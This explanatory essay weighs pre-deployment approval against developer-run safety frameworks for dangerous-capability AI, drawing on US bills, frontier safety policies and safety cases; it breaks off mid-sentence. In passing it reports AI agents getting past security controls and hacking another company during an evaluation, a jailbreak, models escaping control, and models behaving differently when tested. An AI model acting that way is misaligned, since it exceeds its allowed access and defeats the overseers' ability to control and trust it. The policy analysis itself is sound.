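# Whether AI systems with dangerous capabilities should be judged acceptable before deployment

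## The systems at issue and the decision to be made

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can find and exploit flaws in software, help to design biological agents, or pick targets for weapons. These abilities are dangerous if people misuse them or nobody supervises the system, but they are also useful in computer defence, medicine and research. Deployment means making such a system available for real work, whether to the developer's own staff, to a few selected customers or to the public. Developers usually test a system before they deploy it, and the test results inform a decision about who may use it and under what protections. For most of the technology's short history, the developer made that decision. In 2026 the US government has sometimes had a say too. People disagree about who should decide, by what standard, and whether tests before deployment can support a decision at all.

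### Three kinds of system

General-purpose models are the most familiar kind of system at issue. Developers train them on very large collections of text, images and code, and a single model can do many different tasks. An agent is a model with added software that lets it plan, use tools and act on a computer with little supervision. Agents can review scientific literature, propose hypotheses, analyse data and hunt for vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in software that attackers exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

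Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein sequences or whole genomes, and propose new proteins, genes or genomes. AlphaProteo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, designs proteins. Researchers have used another such model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. Many of the designs fail in the laboratory, so researchers still have to test them, but this takes much less time than devising candidates by hand.

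Armed forces use AI to select targets and to advise commanders. Targeting software sorts through drone footage and other sensor data and proposes what to strike or, in an autonomous weapon, attacks without waiting for approval. Advisory software summarises a situation and recommends a course of action. The underlying model may be an ordinary image classifier or a general-purpose model of the sort used to draft office emails. In military use, the danger comes as much from the role people give the system as from any unusual abilities it has.

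These categories overlap. Developers are adding chat interfaces to biological design tools, and general-purpose agents can operate them for someone, so people without specialist training can use these tools. It is unclear how much this adds to the risk, and Bengio and colleagues found little research on it.

In each domain, the stakes rise when a system replaces human reasoning. Here, that means the system does a whole task of judgement that a person used to do, and nobody checks each step. An analyst who asks a model to mark the vehicles in a photograph, and then looks at the photograph, is still doing the reasoning. The system has replaced her reasoning if it gives her a ranked list of targets drawn from ten thousand photographs and she has a minute to approve it. This has already partly happened in computer attacks. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its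 models for 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points.

A common remedy is a "human in the loop", a person who reviews and approves actions before the system carries them out, but this helps less than one might hope. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI assistance, participants corrected the system's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Military command is very different from data labelling, but a tired officer with a queue of recommendations has, if anything, more reason to approve them without checking carefully. Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch mistakes. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to spot tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

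### Dual use and its measurement

A dual-use capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. In computing, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. Whoever finds such a flaw first can repair it or use it to take control of other people's machines, and the search is the same in both cases. In chemistry and biology, researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic. In the military domain, software that picks out people in drone footage can find survivors for a rescue team or targets for an artillery unit.

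Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from being misused, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and limiting who has access. Many capabilities are dual-use, so safeguards can also block legitimate work. A filter that blocks every question about exploiting software also blocks a hospital technician trying to defend a network, and Bengio and colleagues warn that broad restrictions of this sort can weaken defence. Large developers put several layers of safeguards around their general-purpose models, but only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any. The danger that remains once safeguards are working is called residual risk, and the decision whether to deploy a system is mostly about that risk.

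The decision is based on two kinds of evidence, capability evaluations and uplift studies. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, usually before release, for instance by giving it exam questions or a deliberately vulnerable computer to break into. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the system than with the tools they already had. Researchers give the same task to two groups, one with the system and one with only the internet, and compare the results.

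A system can score very well on capability tests and still give a novice little practical help. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, but that result doesn't show how far a novice with o3 would get, because the novice still has to obtain materials and handle them without ruining the experiment. National security law and the treaty against biological weapons prevent researchers from testing this by asking volunteers to make a pathogen. Researchers instead use harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue that the result applies to making a pathogen.

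### From training to open weights

Developers have several chances to stop, and those chances differ in how much they can take back afterwards.

The earliest decision point comes with training. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the main training run lasts weeks or months, so a developer with doubts has time to act on them. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, halt the run, or delete the finished weights (the numerical parameters that hold what the model has learned). The developer loses the money spent but can otherwise fully reverse the decision to train, provided that nobody else has a copy of the weights. This condition matters more than it used to. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand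 the best-resourced attackers.

The next stage is use inside the company, where the most advanced systems often first do real work. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), outsiders know far less about how companies make this decision than about public releases, and some researchers suspect that formal procedures for it are largely absent. The news outlet Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, doubt whether their companies can safely release the most advanced models they now use internally (relayed in Business Standard, *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*). A company can switch off an internal system at once, but the system's work remains, and there is a lot of it. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80%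 of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Agents have also got past security controls and reached real systems outside their assigned tasks, so the effects of internal use may not stay inside the company.

Trusted access opens a capability only to vetted users, and in 2026 it has become a common way to release the strongest models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 at the request of the Trump administration, and that hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026).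 On 30 September, Google similarly withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). With trusted access, a developer can revoke each user's access individually and knows whom to ask when something goes wrong.

When a developer offers public access through its own servers, anyone can send requests but the weights never leave the company. The developer can still watch for misuse, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall answers that users have already saved. Other developers could also, in principle, copy some of the model's ability through distillation, a technique in which they train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one.

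When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the parameters, and anyone can copy, run and alter the model on their own machines. People often call this "open source", though the training code and data usually stay private. The release cannot be reversed. Hosting sites can take a dangerous model down, which will deter casual users, but copies survive elsewhere and a determined person will find one. Users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model, and nobody can force them to install a fix. Open weights also have considerable benefits: researchers can examine the model closely, people who could never afford to train one can adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and a clinic can keep patient data on its own computers.

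Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, which complicates any decision to hold back. If that gap holds, a developer that keeps a capability on its own servers may delay its spread by months, until someone else publishes something similar. That delay can be very useful if defenders use it to repair software, but less so if they need to develop a vaccine.

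### Three meanings of "acceptable"

Even when testing is complete and the safeguards are working, somebody must decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. "Acceptable" has at least three meanings.

"Acceptable" can mean that harm stays below a fixed limit. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers seldom set such limits. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require further protection. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a threshold is only a proxy for risk. For example, it often doesn't account for how many people want to carry out the attack that the capability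 would make easier.

In a second sense, a system is acceptable if its benefits exceed its harms. The usual method compares the benefits with the expected harm, which is the sum of each harmful outcome's probability multiplied by its size. A system can pass this test even if its risk exceeds a fixed limit, provided the benefits are large enough. Ziosi and colleagues consider the test poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and much of the harm cannot be priced.

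Under the remaining test, a system need only be no worse than the available alternatives. European transport regulation has a principle of this kind, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. For AI, the test uses marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what is already possible with existing tools. Its weakness is that the result depends on what the system is compared with. Developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If they all compare against the latest release, total risk can rise without any single increase looking large.

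The tests can give different results for the same model. In an example with invented numbers, a model finds flaws in hospital software. With safeguards in place, there is a 5 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses it to cause a $10 billion shutdown, an expected harm of $50 million a year. Hospitals that use it avoid $300 million a year in ordinary ransomware losses. The model easily passes a test that weighs benefits against harms, but it fails a fixed limit of 1 in 1,000. If a rival product already on the market carries a 6 in 1,000 chance, the model also passes the test of being no worse than the alternative. But unlike a new train, which usually replaces an old one, a new AI model adds to the models already in use. If the rival stays on sale and the two risks are independent, hospitals now face a chance of about 11 in 1,000.

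### Four positions

The debate has four positions. Supporters of prior approval want to require an authority's agreement before any system above some level of danger is released. The United States may already have a version of this in practice. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration has not published, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. Conditional release leaves the decision with developers, who test each system against their own capability thresholds and deploy it once the matching safeguards are in place. Under release by default, anyone who wants to restrict a system must show that it adds serious risk beyond what existing tools already allow. Advocates of prohibition hold that some systems should not be deployed at all, however well they perform in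 tests. The clearest candidate is AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a laboratory result predicts harm outside the laboratory and whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool. Even perfect data would not settle how to weigh a small chance of enormous harm against nearly certain benefits, or who must prove their case when the evidence is thin. Another question is who should judge, since the company developing a system knows it best but also has the most to gain from releasing it.

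## The case for approval before release

Under prior approval, the developer no longer has the last word, because an authority has to agree before release. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. The harm could be very large and impossible to undo, and it could fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
2. The developer gains from release and knows more about the system than anyone else.
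3. Tests can tell at least some dangerous systems from safe ones.
4. Waiting for a review costs less than releasing the wrong system.

The argument needs all four. If tests reveal nothing, for example, a review only makes everybody wait.

### Harm to people who never agreed to it

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models because they could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a sophisticated cyberattack. Sexton admits that such catastrophes were still theoretical in August 2026, though the abilities behind them were already real, especially in computing. The premise can still hold, since it is about what could happen, but nobody can estimate the probability from a record of past disasters.

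The case for approval before release depends on the limits of lawsuits as well as the size of the possible harm. Most American businesses sell their products without prior approval and pay damages if something goes wrong. The threat of a lawsuit works well as long as the company can pay. A large AI developer could compensate a hospital chain for a week's outage, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Once the damages exceed everything the company owns, its shareholders lose no more from a million deaths than from a hundred thousand. Consent also matters, because a model can harm people who never chose to use it, such as the hospital's patients, as well as customers who accepted the terms of service.

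The case for prior approval is stronger for pathogens than for computer attacks. Nobody can recall a virus that spreads between people, but the victim of an intrusion can often restore its systems from a backup and loses mostly money, although an attack on a power grid or an intensive care unit can kill people. Supporters of prior approval therefore have to say which harms count. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, attempted this in the version introduced in July. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, which amounts to a test of marginal risk. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal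 government, so a review on these terms would cover little military use.

### What the developer wants and what it knows

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat who has since introduced a licensing bill, said in October that voluntary commitments would fail because there is "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The profit motive suggests that a company will judge its own model too leniently. The collective action problem would remain even if every executive were scrupulous, because a company that holds a model back for another month of tests loses customers to a rival that doesn't. If an authority makes them all wait, a cautious company no longer loses its place in the market, at least to rivals under that authority's control.

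Developers know their own systems best, which is both a reason to want an outside check and the main obstacle to one. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, and that most of the people able to evaluate the strongest systems work for the companies that build them. By comparison, the US government has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models when developers volunteer them. Its budget is $15 million, a small fraction of what one leading model costs to develop. Sexton wants CAISI to receive at least $100 million a year.

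Without something like that increase, a legal requirement would not mean much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a related proposal, observes that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every major release. An overstretched reviewer can delay everyone's releases, or it can approve models based on the developer's own figures, which leaves the decision with the developer.

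### Whether tests can sort the dangerous from the safe

The premise about tests is only that they can catch some dangerous systems. Capability evaluations can already show that one model can find software flaws and another can't. But a regulator needs to know whether a particular model with particular safeguards will lead to serious harm, which depends partly on how well outsiders will attack those safeguards later. In June 2026 the government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Earlier safety evaluations had not prevented this.

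The task may also be getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes more difficult as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). If she is right, outside scrutiny is becoming harder to provide as the need for it grows.

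Sexton proposes relying less on any single test, because he considers a verdict of "safe" an assessment and not a scientific fact. Reviews would continue during development and after release, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get a new model first. Any decision to block or release a model would be for a limited time and as reversible as possible. This is a sensible design, but it helps least with open weights, because releasing them can't be undone.

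### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful system or refusing a good one. A stricter reviewer approves fewer harmful systems but refuses more good ones, and only better tests reduce both errors.

Suppose that a proportion *p* of the models that developers submit are harmful, and that the review catches a share *s* of these. Each one it stops averts harm worth *H*. The review also wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good models, at a cost of *B* each, and it makes every model wait, at a cost of *d*. The expected gain from reviewing a model is then:

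*p* × *s* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* − *d*

In an invented example, 2% of models are harmful, each harmful model could cause $100 billion of damage, and reviewers catch half of them. Review then averts an average of $1 billion of harm per model reviewed. If reviewers also reject 10% of good models, at a cost of $5 billion each, the average loss is $0.49 billion per model reviewed. If delay costs another $0.3 billion, the net benefit is about $0.21 billion. If reviewers catch only 30% of harmful models, there is a net loss of $0.19 billion. There is also a net loss if they catch half but attackers would have caused half of the averted damage anyway by using another model.

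The premise about delay is therefore weaker than it looks. In this example, a wrong release does over 300 times as much harm as a delay, but review can still do more harm than good because every model has to wait and few are dangerous. The balance depends on how good the tests are and what else attackers can obtain. If the possible harm is large enough, even a poor test does more good than harm, which is why supporters of prior approval emphasize pandemics.

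Reviewers also have their own reasons to prefer one error over the other. A drug regulator that approves a harmful medicine faces identifiable victims and legislative hearings, but patients seldom find out that they would have benefited from a medicine it held back. Critics of drug approval have long argued that this makes regulators too strict. Sexton, who favours vetting, concedes that agencies like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years or even decades to act, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Officials reviewing AI systems may not lean the same way. According to AP, President Trump regards the industry as an engine of the stock market, and an official who answers to him might find it easier to approve a system.

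### Four bills in Congress

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once advocated licensing the most powerful AI models. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring developers from deploying any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations unless they took part in testing by the Department of Energy. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Review remains voluntary under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

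*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills: Schiff's MONITOR Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would instead involve the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, describes the bill's terms.

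| Bill | Who tests | Who decides | Standard | If no decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, which must approve each release | The conditions for a licence | The model presumably waits, since release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, who can block release | Safety standards set by government | The model still has to pass the tests and meet the standards, but blocking it takes an order |
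| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government steps in | No binding federal safety standards | The developer can release, since it needs no approval |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The NSA makes recommendations, which the developer must generally carry out | Whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The developer may deploy after 30 days, or 60 if the review is extended |

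Only the MONITOR Act would strictly require prior approval, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is furthest from prior approval. In the July version, a private verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that nobody, in government or outside it, has to decide before release whether the model should go out. The revised bill doesn't seem to address this. It would let stricter state laws stand, according to Trahan's summary of 19 November, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that it would expand incident reporting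 and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors.

The July text requires the government to act, and the danger must be imminent. A model that would help a patient terrorist over two years is dangerous, but may not be imminently so. Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a draft with an even higher bar, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only a federal judge could order a model stopped, and only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A licensing rule would make the developer satisfy the authority, whereas Anthropic's draft would make the government satisfy a court and leave the model on the market if the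 evidence was thin.

The sponsors also disagree about who should do the testing. Developers pay the private verifiers that audit them, and Sexton warns that badly designed verifiers could become rubber stamps. Gottheimer doubts that outside organisations have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five leading developers, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. This seems right if Congress funds the testing.

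SAFE is the only one of the first three that would test models before internal use as well as before release. This is an advantage because a check only at public release would have come too late to prevent the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. That incident prompted several of the proposals, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capability. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers may have replaced their current models several times.

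Under the American AI Security Act, a developer can go ahead if the NSA misses its review deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay and gives the agency a reason to hurry. But unfamiliar models are likely to take the longest to assess, and could therefore be released before their review is finished. The bill also requires a new review after a substantial modification, so reviews could back up in a busy year. The rule's effect would depend heavily on whether the deadline is paused when a developer is slow to hand over material.

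None of this is close to becoming law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but their majorities (at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues) fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

People on both sides argue from industries that already need permission. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that AI systems should be "proven safe" like medicines. In a May 2026 critique, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro calls this comparison "fundamentally misplaced". Sexton also compares AI to nuclear energy and cars. Cars are a bad example because their regulation is closer to conditional release: American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards,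 and the regulator tests samples and orders recalls afterwards.

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the FDA that the drug is safe for the use on its label and give substantial evidence, from well-controlled trials, that it works. None of the four bills would make an AI developer show any benefit. A drug is also a fixed substance that mostly harms the person who takes it, and a trial of several thousand patients will reveal the harm if it happens often enough. The worst harms from an AI model depend on a few malicious people among millions of users, and a trial cannot recruit them. A general-purpose model also has no stated use to judge it against. Before the first trial of a drug in humans, the company files its plan and waits 30 days, and it can start the trial if the FDA raises no objection. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill has much the same rule, but a first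 trial exposes a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision, while a model release can reach the whole public in a day.

An aircraft manufacturer must show, through analysis and flight tests, that its design meets published airworthiness standards. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours works because engineers know how often a pump or a sensor fails and can combine those rates. Nobody has failure rates for the parts of a language model, and it isn't clear what the parts would be. The Boeing 737 MAX is also a warning about letting manufacturers check their own work. Boeing employees did much of its certification on the regulator's behalf, and two crashes killed 346 people after the aircraft entered service. Congress might consider this case when it decides who should pay the private verifiers of AI systems.

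The applicant for a nuclear plant must give reasonable assurance of adequate protection for public health and safety. It submits an analysis of the specific reactor and site, including how an accident could unfold. Inspectors then work at the plant full time, much as SAFE's evaluators would work inside AI companies. Unlike an AI system, a reactor stays in one place and can't be copied over the internet, and its owner doesn't replace the core design every few months.

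In all three industries the applicant carries the burden of proof, and decades of experience have settled what counts as proof. Congress can put the same burden on AI developers by law, but in the early years an AI regulator would have to decide with much less experience to draw on than the FDA has.

### The objection that approval delays without protecting

Castro argues that prior approval would slow useful systems down and leave the public no safer. Developers produce new models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Once a company needs permission, technical decisions become political, and a government in a dispute with a company could hold up all of that company's products. Other countries would keep publishing open-weight models, so restrictions on American companies would do little to stop determined attackers. He thinks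 the underlying problem is that too many important systems run on insecure code, which criminals already exploit without AI. He would rather Congress repaired those systems and funded CAISI to test models in cooperation with developers.

A nine-year review, like the one cited for aircraft, would be absurd for a language model, but the American AI Security Act allows 60 days at most. Sexton's plan would recover some of the benefit lost to delay by giving defenders of critical infrastructure early access. They could then use the delay to repair software before attackers have the same tool, a benefit that Castro doesn't consider. He prefers cooperation, but a developer can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time and has the most reason to do so when the results are bad.

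Castro also compares AI models with speech and publishing, where American law punishes harm afterwards and has long rejected requiring permission beforehand. The comparison has some force for a model that answers questions, but much less for an agent that breaks into a computer, because a break-in is conduct whether a person or an AI does it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act makes roughly this distinction: it includes autonomous attacks and excludes information already public.

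Sexton answers the objection about politics by arguing that the White House already has a veto and uses it without explanation, so a statute with published criteria would be an improvement. That is a fair but limited argument, and he accepts that a future administration could abuse a statutory power too.

Castro's point about foreign models is harder to answer. If open-weight developers are still less than a year behind, an American refusal delays the capability by only months unless other governments impose a similar rule, and *H* in the formula above shrinks to the harm prevented by that delay. So the case for prior approval is strongest when one developer is well ahead of everyone else and defenders can use the extra time. It is weaker when a capability, however dangerous, is about to become available everywhere.

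## The case for conditional release under the developer's own thresholds

Supporters of conditional release agree that some models are too dangerous to release without examining them first, but they would let the developer do the examination. They consider a dangerous capability acceptable once safeguards have reduced the residual risk enough. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind, usually called frontier safety frameworks.

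### Why leave the decision with the developer

A dangerous capability causes harm only if someone wants to misuse it, gets access to the model and defeats its protections. A company that runs the model on its own servers has some control over the last two. Refusing to release the model keeps it from legitimate users, such as hospital technicians, as well as from attackers. Filters and account checks, if they work, can block attackers without blocking legitimate users.

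Even supporters of prior approval accept that the developer knows its own system best. The developer can also act on that knowledge quickly. If outsiders find a way around a filter, the developer can change it the next day without asking anyone to amend a licence.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also argues that developers must test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory and move forward in small steps, because lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. This approach is sensible for failures that show up early and do limited damage, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice. It doesn't help with an engineered pandemic, because the harm would be too great to accept for the sake of learning from it.

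### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI tried releasing a model in steps long before it had a written framework. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English prose. It published the weights of a small version with 124 million parameters but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse, while outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

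The smaller versions gave some indication of what the full one might do, and researchers had time to work on detecting machine-written text. But OpenAI set no figure in advance for how much misuse would stop the next release, so it is hard to know what evidence would have changed its mind. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they said had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, so by November waiting longer would have protected little.

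GPT-2 was harmless by the standards of 2026, so we can learn more from its release about procedure than about danger. OpenAI had no criterion fixed beforehand for that release, and the later frameworks supplied one. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. OpenAI described it as a living document and has since revised it.

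### From threshold to release

The procedure begins with a threshold, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI's ability to improve itself. A High capability makes existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and a Critical one creates new ways. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

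Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defines its thresholds more directly in terms of risk. A model reaches the "critical capability level" for cyber attacks if it helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm. That fits the purpose better than measuring skill alone, but evaluators then have to estimate how many attackers there are and what they would do.

Evaluators then test the model and try to draw out everything it can do, since a model that fails because it lacked a good prompt or the right tools will look safer than it is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates models, found that developers typically plan tests during training, before deployment and after release. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that it gets a warning while there is still time to act. When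 tests leave doubt, a company can err on the side of caution. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did.

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model with a High capability. A model with a Critical capability also needs them during development, because it could do damage or be stolen before release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on how well the safeguards work. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both and assesses the remaining risk.

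Safeguards require substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the staff responsible, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

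Someone must then sign off on the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can overrule it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison published on the forum LessWrong, quotes Google DeepMind's equivalent rule, under which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic could escalate high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors.

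The last choice is the form of release, since a capability may be safe enough for trusted access but not for the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as the first model the company has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI has since moved some of these decisions earlier. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, practical work by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet know how the model will behave. Once people give the model real work, isolation becomes impractical and more depends on whether the model stays within its instructions. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions,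 so it is unclear which ones the group will see.

European law makes part of the procedure compulsory. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must manage systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The Code has an explicit step for accepting risk:

1. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, based at least on capability, including one that the model has not reached.
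2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the total, is acceptable, and it justifies that choice.
3. It applies the criteria with a safety margin, to allow for faulty tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.
4. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards, or restricts, withholds or withdraws the model, and assesses the risk again.

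The developer still draws up the tiers and proposes how much risk to accept, while the Code governs how it reasons about that risk. A regulator can ask for the reasoning, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with the EU rules and a similar California statute. It covers models released outside the company and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some that only staff use.

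### Safety cases

A company that considers its safeguards good enough has to explain why, and the most thorough way to do so is a safety case, which engineers in safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a case for offering a model through the company's servers does not show that publishing its weights would be safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

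A safety case links a claim to evidence by way of an argument. Here is an invented example for a model that knows a great deal of virology:

- **Claim:** A novice who uses the public service gets no meaningful help in making a dangerous virus.
- **Argument:** The novice would need the model's help at twelve separate steps. Filters block most harmful answers, and the company closes an account that keeps asking before its owner has collected enough of them.
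- **Evidence:** Forty testers spent 50 hours each trying to defeat the filters. The most successful got usable answers for two of the twelve steps, and the company closed 38 of the 40 accounts within a day.

Setting the argument out like this makes its weak points easy to find. Real attackers might be more skilled than the testers, or open a new account whenever the company closes one. Ten people who each extract two different answers could pool them. The claim covers novices, not trained virologists, and it holds only if nobody steals the weights. A reviewer can ask for more evidence on any of these points, which is much harder when a company only says it has "robust safeguards".

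The example relies on a control argument, in which the developer accepts that the model has the dangerous ability but claims that the safeguards prevent harm. For a weaker model, the developer could use an inability argument and show that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all. This is simpler, but it stops working as models improve. In the third type, an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to attempt harm even if it could cause it. This is difficult to support with tests because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

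On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures:

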